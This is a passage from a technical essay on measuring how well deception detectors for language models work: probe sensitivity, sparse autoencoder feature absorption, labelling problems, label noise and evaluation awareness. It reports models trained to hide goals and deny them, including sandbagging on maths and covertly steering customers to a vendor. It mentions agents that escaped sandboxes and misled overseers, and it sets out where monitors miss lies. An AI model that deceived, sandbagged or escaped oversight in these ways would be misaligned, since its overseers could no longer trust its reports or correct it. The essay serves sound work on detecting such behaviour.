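This argument is even weaker against lie detectors, because lying depends on what the speaker believes, not on what is true. If a model says "The lie detector will not fire on this sentence" while believing that it will, the statement is a lie, and a detector that fires on it is correct.

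## Sensitivity: whether the detector fires whenever the concept is present

A detector that almost never gives a false alarm can still miss most cases of the concept. When it does, its firing is strong evidence that the concept is present, but its failure to fire is only weak evidence that the concept is absent. Counting its firings also underestimates how common the concept is.

Suppose a lie detector has a sensitivity of 20% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and it runs on 100,000 replies, of which 1,000 are lies. It fires on 200 of the lies and on 99 honest replies, so a firing raises the probability of a lie from 1% to 67%. But it misses the other 800 lies, so using the 299 firings as a count of the lies would underestimate them by a factor of more than three.

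### What silence shows

The likelihood ratio s / f applies only to firings. Silence has its own ratio, which doctors call the negative likelihood ratio:

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − s) / (1 − f)

The negative likelihood ratio is the share of cases with the concept in which the detector doesn't fire, divided by the share of cases without the concept in which it doesn't fire. A failure to fire multiplies the odds that the concept is present by this ratio, so it is strong evidence of absence when the ratio is near 0 and almost no evidence when the ratio is near 1. The table compares the detector above with the one from the earlier base-rate examples, assuming one reply in 100 is a lie.

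| | Sensitivity 20%, false-positive rate 0.1% | Sensitivity 95%, false-positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a firing | 200 | 95 |
| Probability of a lie after a firing | 67% | 49% |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a lie after silence | 0.8% | 0.05% |

The first detector is better for accusing a model of a lie than for clearing it, while the reverse is true of the second. The strong hope that Cooney and colleagues describe includes claims that a model probably lacks a certain goal, and these rely on treating a detector's failure to fire as evidence. An auditor who starts at even odds and wants 95% confidence that the goal is absent needs a negative likelihood ratio of at most 1/19. Even a detector with no false alarms would need a sensitivity of about 95% to reach that.

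Silence on many cases can be strong evidence that a concept is absent, but only if the detector's misses are independent. If a model lied 14 times, a detector that catches 20% of lies would miss all of them with probability 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. But if the detector always misses one kind of lie, a model that tells only that kind will never set it off.

An operator who knows both error rates can correct the count. If the detector fires on a share q of all cases, the base rate is

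p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, q is 0.299% and the formula recovers the true base rate of 1%. The estimate depends heavily on s. If the detector catches only 10% of the lies in actual use, the same 299 firings correspond to about 2,000 lies.

Luikham (2026) reports a real probe with this pattern in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*. The probe sorted replies by Llama 3.1 70B into fabrications, omissions and honest replies. Luikham trained it on replies to prompts that told the model to be honest or to deceive, then tested it on scenarios that gave the model a motive to deceive but no instruction. It labelled 99.5% of the honest replies correctly, but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. A "fabrication" label therefore favours a fabrication over an honest reply by at least 33 to 1, though this ratio is rough because the 0.5% error rate varied between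 runs. An "honest" label could be almost useless as evidence against fabrication, with a negative likelihood ratio of up to 0.84, depending on how many of the missed fabrications the probe labelled as omissions.

### What a feature's strongest examples leave out

People name a sparse autoencoder feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, which don't include the texts it misses. If a feature's top examples are all harmful requests, it could fire on every harmful request or on only one in ten, and the examples would look the same.

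Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how reliably features fire on relevant text. For each feature, they gave a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, 15 short passages that made the feature fire and asked it to write similar ones. They then ran about ten new passages through the model being studied and counted how many made the feature fire. They left any description of the feature out of the prompt because, with one, a failure could mean either that the feature had missed a relevant text or that the description was wrong.

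Most features did well when the test was applied to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the small model Gemma 2 2B. But among 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth. A feature can therefore have a clear meaning on its top examples and still fail to fire on most similar texts.

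The language model might have written bad imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare the new passages with the originals without knowing where each came from. The raters judged 79% of 62 passages that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of 24 passages that had activated it. At least one rater was an author of the study, but the blinding and the similar scores make it unlikely that bad imitations explain most of the misses.

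The 82 and 23 are small shares of 1,347, but all 1,347 features had already passed two filters. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061. They dropped features with fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens of text, and features that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passages that activated them. The first filter removes rare features, which might include one for something like sabotage. The second probably removes features that depend on long contexts. The results don't show how sensitive the other 79% are.

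This kind of sensitivity also differs from sensitivity to the concept the feature is named after. Suppose all the examples of a "harmful request" feature are about weapons. The feature could get a perfect score by firing on every new passage about weapons, yet miss every request for help with fraud.

Sensitivity was lower in wider autoencoders, which have more features. It averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The decline also appeared across seven autoencoder designs and remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire.

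Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, give a different explanation for autoencoders in which only the k highest-scoring features can fire. They trained such autoencoders on the older model GPT-2 and varied the width and k separately. When they reworded a text without changing its meaning, features that fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations often stopped firing. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered those features' average sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497, while quadrupling the width hardly changed it. A feature just above the cutoff can drop out when rewording slightly raises another feature's score. In one autoencoder, the features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6% of the time.

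The two studies disagree about k as well as width, because Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity rose slightly when more features were active. The filter for rare features can't explain the disagreement, because the features that Huang and colleagues call rare fire thousands of times in two million tokens, far above the filter's minimum of 15. But their autoencoders were much smaller, with at most 12,288 features, and the effect of width may appear only in larger ones. Whatever the explanation, anyone who wants to treat a feature's failure to fire as evidence that the concept is absent has to measure that feature's sensitivity in the autoencoder they are using.

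### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

Some misses follow from the way autoencoders learn. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where another feature that responds to that word fired instead.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It happens when one concept (the child, here the word "short") always comes with a more general one (the parent, "starts with S"). Let the model represent the parent by the direction p and the child by c, both of length one and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then p + c. An autoencoder can rebuild it in two ways:

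- It can fire a parent feature along p and a child feature along c, each with a strength of 1. A penalty on the total strength is then 2.
- It can fire a single child feature along p + c, with a strength of √2, and keep the parent feature silent. The penalty is then about 1.41.

Both rebuild the activation exactly, so training favours the second. The child feature then carries the parent's information, and the parent feature does not fire where the child occurs.

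Chanin and colleagues built an artificial data set in which the parent concept was present in 25% of cases and the child concept in 5%, always with the parent. The learned parent feature fired in exactly the 20% of cases where the parent appeared without the child. It therefore had perfect specificity and 80% sensitivity overall, but zero sensitivity when the child was present. When the same concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them correctly.

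Information about the concept was still present in the language model, and the model used it, even though the feature named after the concept did not fire. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the word's first letter. When the researchers first took out the part of that feature along the "starts with S" direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

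Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds trained by others. In autoencoders that allowed few active features, the letter features tended to miss many words but were usually right when they fired. In those that allowed more, the letter features tended to catch more words but fire wrongly more often. No autoencoder feature matched an ordinary linear probe at identifying first letters. Missed first letters are easy to find because anyone can check the spelling. If a general "deception" feature missed lies about money, nobody could discover this without a collection of such lies.

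*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a blog post, describes partial absorption, in which the parent feature sometimes fires weakly instead of not firing at all. A lower threshold would detect some of those cases. The post also finds that absorption can occur when the child sometimes appears without the parent, and that making the encoder and decoder share their weights removes absorption in artificial data.

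Better labels alone would not solve the problem. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from 16,384 concepts, so they knew when each concept was present. They trained five kinds of autoencoder with 4,096 features each, because real autoencoders probably also have fewer features than the model has concepts. None detected the concepts perfectly, and there was again a trade-off between missed cases and wrong firings.

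### When one word covers several internal patterns

A probe trained with labels avoids absorption, but it can still miss cases because a model may not represent everything people call "deception" in the same way. People use the word for bluffs, omissions, forged documents and white lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the easiest situation for a detector as one in which the model has a deception feature that must activate whenever it deceives, but a model may not have such a feature.

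A linear detector may be unable to catch every kind of deception. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that a single flat boundary can separate a concept's cases from all others roughly when the smallest convex region around those cases does not touch the smallest one around the rest. Suppose fabrications lie at −3 along some direction, honest replies at 0 and omissions at 3. Any threshold along that direction that catches both kinds of deception will also catch the honest replies between them. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so another direction may separate the groups, but training a probe only on fabrications does not favor that direction.

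Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested how much the kind of deception matters. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, as Cooney and colleagues did. They wrote a general instruction to be deceptive and instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. They tested the probes on ten collections of the model's own honest and deceptive replies.

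| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten collections |
|---|---|
| General instruction to deceive | 0.689 |
| One universal probe, chosen on separate validation replies | 0.721 |
| A different probe for each collection, chosen with hindsight | 0.797 |

The universal probe gained 0.032, and the matched probes gained 0.108. The matched probes' gain is partly an artefact, because the best of 16 probes on a given collection will look good even if the probes differ only by chance. To check this, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each collection and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so much of the advantage is real.

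Choosing a probe in advance is harder. On artificial collections that each contained one known kind of deception, the probe for that kind was among the best three in 8 of 16 cases and beat the general probe in 12. Many probes did well on several of the collections, and six of the 16 probes gave highly correlated scores. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly detect a shared intent to deceive. An AUROC of 0.797 is still low.

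*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports both the share of lies caught and the AUROC for the same linear probe, with a fixed threshold, on four kinds of lie told by Mistral Small 3.1. The last column gives results for separate probes, each trained on the kind of lie it was tested on. These probes read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the reply had been deceptive.

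| Kind of lie | Lies caught | AUROC | Lies caught by a probe trained on this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 99% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender, which it had to keep secret | 10% | 0.56 | 100% |
| Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects | 76% | 0.31 | 66% |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0% | 0.13 | 81% |

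The probe's sensitivity is an average over the lies in the test. It is 89% if nine in ten lies are of the first kind and the rest are of the last, and 10% if those proportions are reversed.

The 76% sensitivity in the third row is unimpressive because the probe also fired on at least 59% of the honest answers. An AUROC can't be lower than the sensitivity times the specificity, so an AUROC of 0.31 means that the specificity was at most 0.31 / 0.76, or 41%. The probe's likelihood ratio was therefore at most 0.76 / 0.59, or about 1.3.

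The failure in the last row also occurs in another model. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) rebuilt a published deception direction for Llama 3.3 70B and found an AUROC of 0.148 on the same kind of lie, so honest replies usually scored higher than lies. The sum of two directions, one for whether the model knows the answer and one for the persona it adopts, worked better. It separated lies from honest replies better than a trained probe at the same depth did in all four models tested, although both were near chance in a Qwen model.

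There is also evidence that deception has a common pattern across cases. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with a mean AUROC of 1.000, and that deception probes transferred between model families. In Luikham's study, the directions for instructed and uninstructed deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.01 by chance. A simpler probe that only had to separate deception from honesty reached a balanced accuracy of 89% when trained on instructed cases and tested on uninstructed ones. These results fit those of Natarajan and colleagues if different kinds of deception share one component and differ in others. A translated lie is still the same kind of lie, so success across languages is weak evidence that a probe will detect other kinds.

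An operator could run a separate probe for each kind of lie and raise an alarm if any of them fires. This increases sensitivity, but the false alarms accumulate. Sixteen probes with a false-positive rate of 1% each would together fire on about 15% of honest replies if their errors were independent. To guarantee a total below 1% however the errors overlap, each probe would need a rate of about 0.06%. That requires a stricter threshold, at which each probe will catch fewer lies of its own kind.

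### What a handful of positives can establish

Measuring sensitivity requires cases in which the concept is present, and for the most worrying concepts there may be very few. Suppose a probe catches ten lies out of ten. If the lies are independent, a probe with a sensitivity of 74% would do this about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the researcher can be 95% confident only that the sensitivity is above about 74%. With one miss, that bound falls to about 61%.

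| Positive cases, all caught | 95% lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The rule of three applies to misses as well as false alarms. Even though the probe in *AgentDecept* caught all 37 falsifying trajectories at its loosest setting, that result supports a lower bound of only 92% on its sensitivity at that setting.

The uncertainty about sensitivity matters much more when the detector doesn't fire than when it does. If the false-positive rate is 1%, a firing has a likelihood ratio of 74 at 74% sensitivity and 100 at 100% sensitivity, which is strong evidence either way. But the negative likelihood ratio is 0.26 at 74% sensitivity and zero at 100%. If an auditor starts at even odds and the detector doesn't fire, the probability that the model lied would be 21% in the first case and zero in the second.

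It can take fewer positive examples to train a good probe than to show that it is good. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes for spam and dishonesty on one to ten positive examples and many more negatives, which were 1,750 ordinary emails for spam and 340 honest replies for dishonesty. For the five best kinds of probe, using all the negatives instead of only as many as there were positives raised the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty. The extra negatives did not clearly help when the spam probes trained on emails were applied to text messages.

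Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure these gains because they only simulated the shortage and kept back a test set in which half the cases were positive. A researcher with only ten positives must divide them between training and testing. If a probe trained on five detects all of the other five, the lower bound on its sensitivity is only 55%. The researcher could instead train ten probes, each on nine of the positives, and test each on the one left out. This uses every example, but the ten results come from different probes with overlapping training data, so the 74% bound does not strictly apply to the final probe.

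Artificial positive examples help much more with training a probe than with measuring its sensitivity. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write new spam from the few real examples. Doubling the number of positives raised the detection rate by about 10 percentage points, but performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number. Some of the generated emails were also very similar to one another. A probe that catches one of them will probably catch its near copies, so a hundred such emails test it less thoroughly than a hundred independent ones.

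The same applies to real lies from one scenario. If ten lies are spread evenly over five kinds, catching both lies of one kind gives a lower bound of only 22% on sensitivity to that kind. The 74% bound then applies only to lies drawn from the same mixture, and sensitivity to an untested sixth kind could still be zero.

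## How presence is established in the test cases

Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires labelled test cases. Doctors who evaluate a blood test for cancer can take the labels from biopsies. Nothing comparable exists for what a language model believes or intends, so when a researcher labels a reply "deceptive", other researchers can reasonably dispute the label.

Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the main bottleneck in research on deception detection is a lack of examples that researchers can confidently call deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. This is close to the attitude reading of presence, so the labels have to reflect the model's beliefs and goals.

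### Three problems with labelling deception

Misleading behaviour can be a reflex rather than an attempt to influence what someone concludes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss a model that other researchers had trained to assess loan applications. The model summarised each application, and a second copy made the decision from the summary. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants.

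Telling a strategy from a habit requires changing what the target believes and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. For example, a dog that whines at the door to play outside may seem to be tricking its owner, but if it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors.

The second problem is role-play. One scenario in MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the documents were secure, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK would label the reply dishonest, though the model seems to have treated the prompt as a writing exercise. When Smith and his co-authors asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher had,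 but it rarely gave that answer for prompts taken from real applications.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then asked about its identity. A researcher who assumes that Gemini still believes it is Gemini would label the answer "I am Qwen" a lie. But Gemini kept to this answer under ordinary questioning, which it did not do when the prompt told it to "pretend" to be Qwen. The researchers conclude that the original prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief, which would make the answer honest.

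Asking the model directly can't resolve these cases, because a model that is keeping up a lie will also lie when asked about it. Researchers therefore have to infer its belief from other contexts, in which it may believe something else. They can usually assume that animals want things like food and safety, and can then infer what an animal believes from how it acts. A language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs, and its only actions in a conversation are its statements. If two statements conflict, it isn't obvious which one the model believes.

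Some test cases may have no correct label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda hold that a model has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behaviour. Several attributions may predict that behaviour equally well, and then better measurement would not settle which is correct.

### Five workarounds

The same paper examines five ways around these problems and finds all of them useful but none sufficient.

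One approach is to label statements the model knows to be false, whatever its intention. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but all three problems recur in a new form. A model can say something false by reflex, it is unclear whether fiction counts as false, and the prompt may have changed what the model believes.

Another method is to take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If the model writes that it intends to deceive the user, there is little doubt about the label, and the researchers accept such labels for the models of late 2025. But this method labels every lie without a written intention as honest. A test set built this way can't show whether a detector picks up deception in general or only deception that the model has spelled out, and more capable models may deceive without spelling it out.

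Researchers can also train a "model organism", a model with a known trait such as a hidden goal. Ordinary fine-tuning may teach the model only to act as if it had the trait. A more promising method is to train the model on invented documents that present a false claim as fact. This sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially if the claim is implausible, so researchers still have to check what the model believes, using the same methods they would use on any other model.

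The fourth workaround is to study deception in ordinary use, especially by agents, whose actions can contradict their words. But real incidents have more possible explanations than constructed ones, and the DeepMind researchers thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) cites later incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes and tried to mislead people, seemingly aware that their overseers would object. To label these incidents, researchers would have to determine whether the agents really were aware of that.

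Finally, one can train a detector on simple deception and hope that it also works on strategic deception. According to the paper, this may succeed, but nobody can show that it has without examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A developer would want evidence that the detector works before pausing a deployment because it fired.

### Labelling falsehoods the model knows to be false

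Hollinsworth's group chose the first of these workarounds for FIBS ("Falsehoods in Broad Settings"), a collection of 163,016 transcripts for training lie detectors. A transcript counts as positive if the assistant's last reply asserts something that the model believes is false, whatever the motive. True statements, even misleading ones, count only if the model believes they are false. The researchers say this avoids many, but not all, of the problems with labelling deception.

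The definition still requires a standard for belief. They accept any one of three criteria, each of which supports a different reading of presence.

| Criterion | The model counts as believing a statement if | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual evidence | The text before the reply contains clear evidence for it | Decodability |
| Neutral elicitation | The model asserts it once the researchers remove a pressure to deny it | Use, in the neutral setting |
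| Training-instilled belief | The model does well on training data that it could not have predicted well without taking the statement to be true | Use, in settings like the training data |

Contextual evidence is the easiest to apply. In one transcript, a tool denies access to a customer's account because of a fraud investigation, and the assistant tells the customer the account is in good standing. Anyone can label this reply by reading it. But the label doesn't show that the model noticed the contradiction, which is uncertain in FIBS, where the longest transcripts run to 190,000 tokens.

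The label shows even less about intention. Most of the replies in FIBS came from models other than the ones the researchers probed, and many of the models that wrote them had hidden instructions to lie. The probed model only reads such a reply, so it can't have meant to mislead anyone with it. FIBS also includes social deduction games, in which some players have to lie about their role. Under the rubric for checking labels, a role "never makes a false assertion truthful", so a player's lie is a positive case even though everyone has agreed to play. Counting these lies as positive by definition is legitimate for a detector of falsehoods but would be a mistake for a detector of deceit.

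Neutral elicitation gives better evidence of belief, because the model has to produce the answer itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model a set of multiple-choice questions ten times and kept the questions it answered the same way every time. They then added a hint from an "answer key" and counted the model as deceptive if it switched to the hinted answer. But an answer key is evidence as well as pressure, so the model may have sincerely changed its mind. The researchers partly avoided this problem by asking afterwards whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. If a model that switched says "yes", that is false even if the hint persuaded it, provided that it knows what it would otherwise have said.

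The third criterion works well for famous facts, which any competent model has learned. Hidden goals are harder to establish, because a model may do well on the training data through a reflex, without having the goal. Even a belief that training has instilled may depend on the context. The same researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to deny doing so. The prompt for free-tier customers differed by only one line, but with them the model behaved like the original model. When a free-tier user asked about the hidden goal and the model denied having one, a judging model still labelled the denial a lie. The researchers suggest that the model's free-tier persona "believes" it has no such goal. Training had put the information into the weights, but that did not establish what the model believed when it answered.

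None of the three criteria shows that a model wants to mislead anyone, so none establishes the attitude reading. That may not matter to a company monitoring its agents, since a knowingly false report about a completed task is worth catching whatever the motive. An auditor who wants to report that a model deceived its user needs further evidence. The auditor also can't assume that the sensitivity measured on falsehoods applies to all deception, because the test set has no cases in which a model misleads with true statements.

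### Why test sets favour detectable lies

Checking that a model secretly believes something is itself a way of detecting a lie, which Cooney and colleagues call a form of circularity. A team building test cases for a lie detector can include only lies it has exposed in some other way, so the test doesn't measure how well the detector works on lies that no current method can expose.

Suppose that half of a model's lies leave a trace in its written reasoning. A probe catches 90% of those lies and 30% of the rest, so its overall sensitivity is 60%. If researchers keep only the lies they can confirm from the written reasoning, they will measure a sensitivity of 90%. Collecting more lies of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around 90% without moving the estimate closer to 60%.

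Cooney's group had this problem with their own model organisms. They trained models to hide some behaviour and discarded any reply whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. Most of their detectors had no access to that reasoning. The one that did, a language model, performed best, and they attribute part of its lead to the selection, which had removed the lies that would have been hardest for it to detect. The selection's effect on the other detectors is harder to judge. They leave open whether lies that one method can expose are also easier for other methods to detect.

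Researchers can weaken the circularity by checking for the belief with a task that doesn't prompt the model to hide it. Some of the group's models had learned to assume that the user was a woman and to deny it when asked. The researchers asked one of them to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender, and the model used the feminine form. Across a set of unfamiliar tasks like this, the models built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained gender in 78% of cases on average. An earlier model from another team, which was also supposed to assume a female user, assumed a male one 23% of the time. Such tests are better evidence than a confession because they show that the belief affects the model's behavior outside the training examples, though they can only verify beliefs that have visible effects on some task.

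Many published test sets offer weaker evidence that the concept is present. Cooney's group surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. In three families, the builders had checked only that the model behaved as intended. Confessions are also unreliable evidence, because the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers when the researchers questioned it about four hidden behaviours it had never been trained to have.

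### How wrong labels distort the measured rates

Some labels will be wrong whichever standard researchers adopt. Suppose a share e of the supposed negatives are really positive. A detector with sensitivity s and false-positive rate f fires on a share f of the true negatives and a share s of the hidden positives, so

measured false-positive rate = (1 − e) × f + e × s

FIBS provides a realistic value for e. Claude Fable 5 judged a random sample of transcripts from each part of the collection, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used its disagreements with the stored labels to estimate that 0.74% of the labels were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.57% to 0.99%. The figure is only an illustration here, because it combines errors in both directions and because Claude judged whether the replies were true, not what any model believed. It is low partly because the researchers had already filtered the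 transcripts with other models, removing more than half of the 455,899 they had generated.

When e, the share of replies labelled honest that are actually lies, is 0.74%, a detector that catches 95% of lies and never flags an honest reply appears to have a false-positive rate of 0.70%. Its measured likelihood ratio is about 135, although its real ratio is infinite. In general, the measured ratio can't exceed 1 / e. A detector that catches a share s of lies with no false alarms has a measured ratio of s / (e × s), and real false alarms only lower it. Adding test cases doesn't raise this limit. Even at a base rate of 1 in 10, 95% confidence requires a ratio of 171, so no detector could show on these labels that it meets that standard.

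A researcher who knows e can solve the equation for f:

f = (measured rate − e × s) / (1 − e)

If the measured rate is 1% and the sensitivity is 95%, the real false-positive rate is 0.3%. But this depends heavily on e. At the two ends of the interval for FIBS, the real rate would be 0.46% or 0.06%, so the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 200 to 1,600. The correction also assumes that the detector catches mislabelled lies as often as other lies. It may catch them less often, because a lie that human or model labellers missed is probably subtle.

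Wrong labels among the positives lower the measured sensitivity in the same way. If a share d of the supposed lies are honest, a detector with sensitivity s and false-positive rate f will have a measured sensitivity of (1 − d) × s + d × f. Cooney and colleagues checked a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, in which a wrong answer under pressure counted as a lie. The output of the model they used as a checker conflicted with the official answer for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest replies. If all of these labels were wrong, a detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% would appear to have a sensitivity of 63% and a false-positive rate of 13%. Its likelihood ratio would fall from 95 to less than 5.

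That is the worst case, because an error in the official answers doesn't always make the label wrong. If the model believes the official answer but gives a different one under pressure, its response still contradicts its belief.

### Rechecking the alarms by hand

Hidden positives inflate the measured false-positive rate only when the detector fires on them, so researchers can correct that rate by rechecking only the cases where it fired. Suppose 20,000 replies labeled honest include 200 lies, and a detector catches 60% of lies and never fires on an honest reply. It fires 120 times, for an apparent false-positive rate of 0.6%. A researcher who reads those 120 replies will find that they are all lies and can correct the rate to zero without reading the other 19,880.

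However, the recheck can bias the measured sensitivity. Suppose the test set also contains 100 known lies, of which the detector caught 60. If the researcher adds the 120 newly found lies, the detector appears to have caught 180 out of 220, or 82%. Its real sensitivity is still 60%, because it also missed 80 lies among the replies that nobody reread.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors are less willing to order an invasive procedure such as a biopsy for a patient whose first test was negative. If a study counts only the patients who had the procedure, it leaves out many of the cases the first test missed, so the test looks more sensitive than it is. The study also leaves out many healthy patients who tested negative, which makes the test look less specific than it is.

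The simplest remedy is to measure sensitivity only on the original 100 lies. Alternatively, the researcher can reread a random sample of the replies the detector didn't flag. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 8 lies, which suggests about 80 among all 19,880 and brings the estimate back to 180 out of 300, or 60%. The person rereading the replies shouldn't know which ones the detector flagged, because knowing could make them more willing to see a lie.

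The same bias can arise if researchers question a label only after a detector has failed. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them built by Cooney's group. The probes did poorly on only one, which had learned to give wrong answers to maths questions in English and to deny doing so. Judged by its written reasoning, this model clearly believed it had the goal, since it wrote things like "I am indeed trained to underperform on math questions in English" in the replies tested. The researchers nevertheless suggest that the probe was right and that the model did not necessarily believe it had the hidden goal.

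They have some evidence for this. They gave the same activations to an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and it also did worse on this model than on any other. The probe did much better once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. But the oracle may have failed for the same reason as the probe. If researchers question the labels only when a detector fails, the detector will look better than it is. To avoid this, they would have to decide what evidence of belief they will accept before running the detector, and apply that standard to all eight models.

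### Agreement between methods as a substitute for a standard

Where no standard exists, researchers can check whether a measurement changes as it should when they change the thing it is supposed to measure. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested a method for reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 this way. Anthropic had used the method in an audit before the model's release, and the results suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers acknowledge that the belief itself cannot be observed.

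The method, a natural language autoencoder, uses two language models. One turns an activation into a short written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation. For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from Claude's replies and generated a description of the activation at each one. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions.

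They then made three comparisons that should change how strongly the model believes it is in a test:

- **Tests against ordinary use.** More than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, two showed awareness.
- **Steering.** The researchers added a direction to the activations that separates prompts announcing a test from similar prompts that don't. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried, and fell when they subtracted the direction.
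- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

Together these results make it unlikely that the descriptions are pure invention, although the method does invent details. The results are weaker evidence that the descriptions reveal what the model believes about its situation, because a method that responded to text resembling a benchmark would also detect awareness more often in tests than in realistic rewrites. The two coding transcripts in which the method detected awareness were both about designing evaluations, so it was probably responding to the topic. The steering results don't rule this out, because adding a direction for "test" to the activations could put the topic into the descriptions without changing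 the model's beliefs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measurement moves in the same direction as the belief. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time, and the choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 5% of transcripts would show awareness by chance. The method can also miss awareness. On a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed awareness less often than the model expressed it in words. An auditor can therefore use the measurement to compare evaluations, but it doesn't provide the sensitivity and false-positive rate needed to apply Bayes' theorem.

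Those rates can, in principle, be calculated from agreement alone if there are at least three detectors. When three detectors run on the same cases and each either fires or stays silent, there are eight possible patterns. Their shares add up to one, so the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the base rate and two error rates for each detector. Two detectors are not enough because they provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

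The calculation requires the detectors' errors to be independent, as does multiplying likelihood ratios. If a probe, an autoencoder and a model reading the transcript all respond to the wording of a benchmark, they will all detect the concept in conversations that merely discuss benchmarks. The calculation would then count their agreement as evidence that the concept is present and overestimate the specificity of all three.

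## How distribution shift changes sensitivity and specificity

Even with perfect labels, a test establishes a detector's error rates only for the cases in the test set. To infer that a concept is present because the detector fired, we also need the fourth premise, that the same rates hold where the detector is used. A distribution shift is any difference between the test cases and the cases the detector is used on. Some shifts don't affect sensitivity or specificity, some change one or both, and some preserve the order in which the detector ranks cases but make its threshold wrong.

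### What each shift leaves unchanged

Let y be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The model turns a text x into an activation h, and the probe turns h into a score v. With a threshold of T, the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f are

s = P(v > T | y = 1)

f = P(v > T | y = 0)

A shift can occur at any step from y to v. In the table, k is the kind of case, such as fiction or a factual answer.

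| What shifts | What changes | What stays the same | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base rate | P(y) | P(x given y) | Both rates hold, but the posterior changes |
| The mix of cases | P(k given y) | P(x given k and y) | One or both rates change, but the rates for each kind hold |
| The model | P(h given x) | P(x and y) | Either rate can change, and so can the AUROC |
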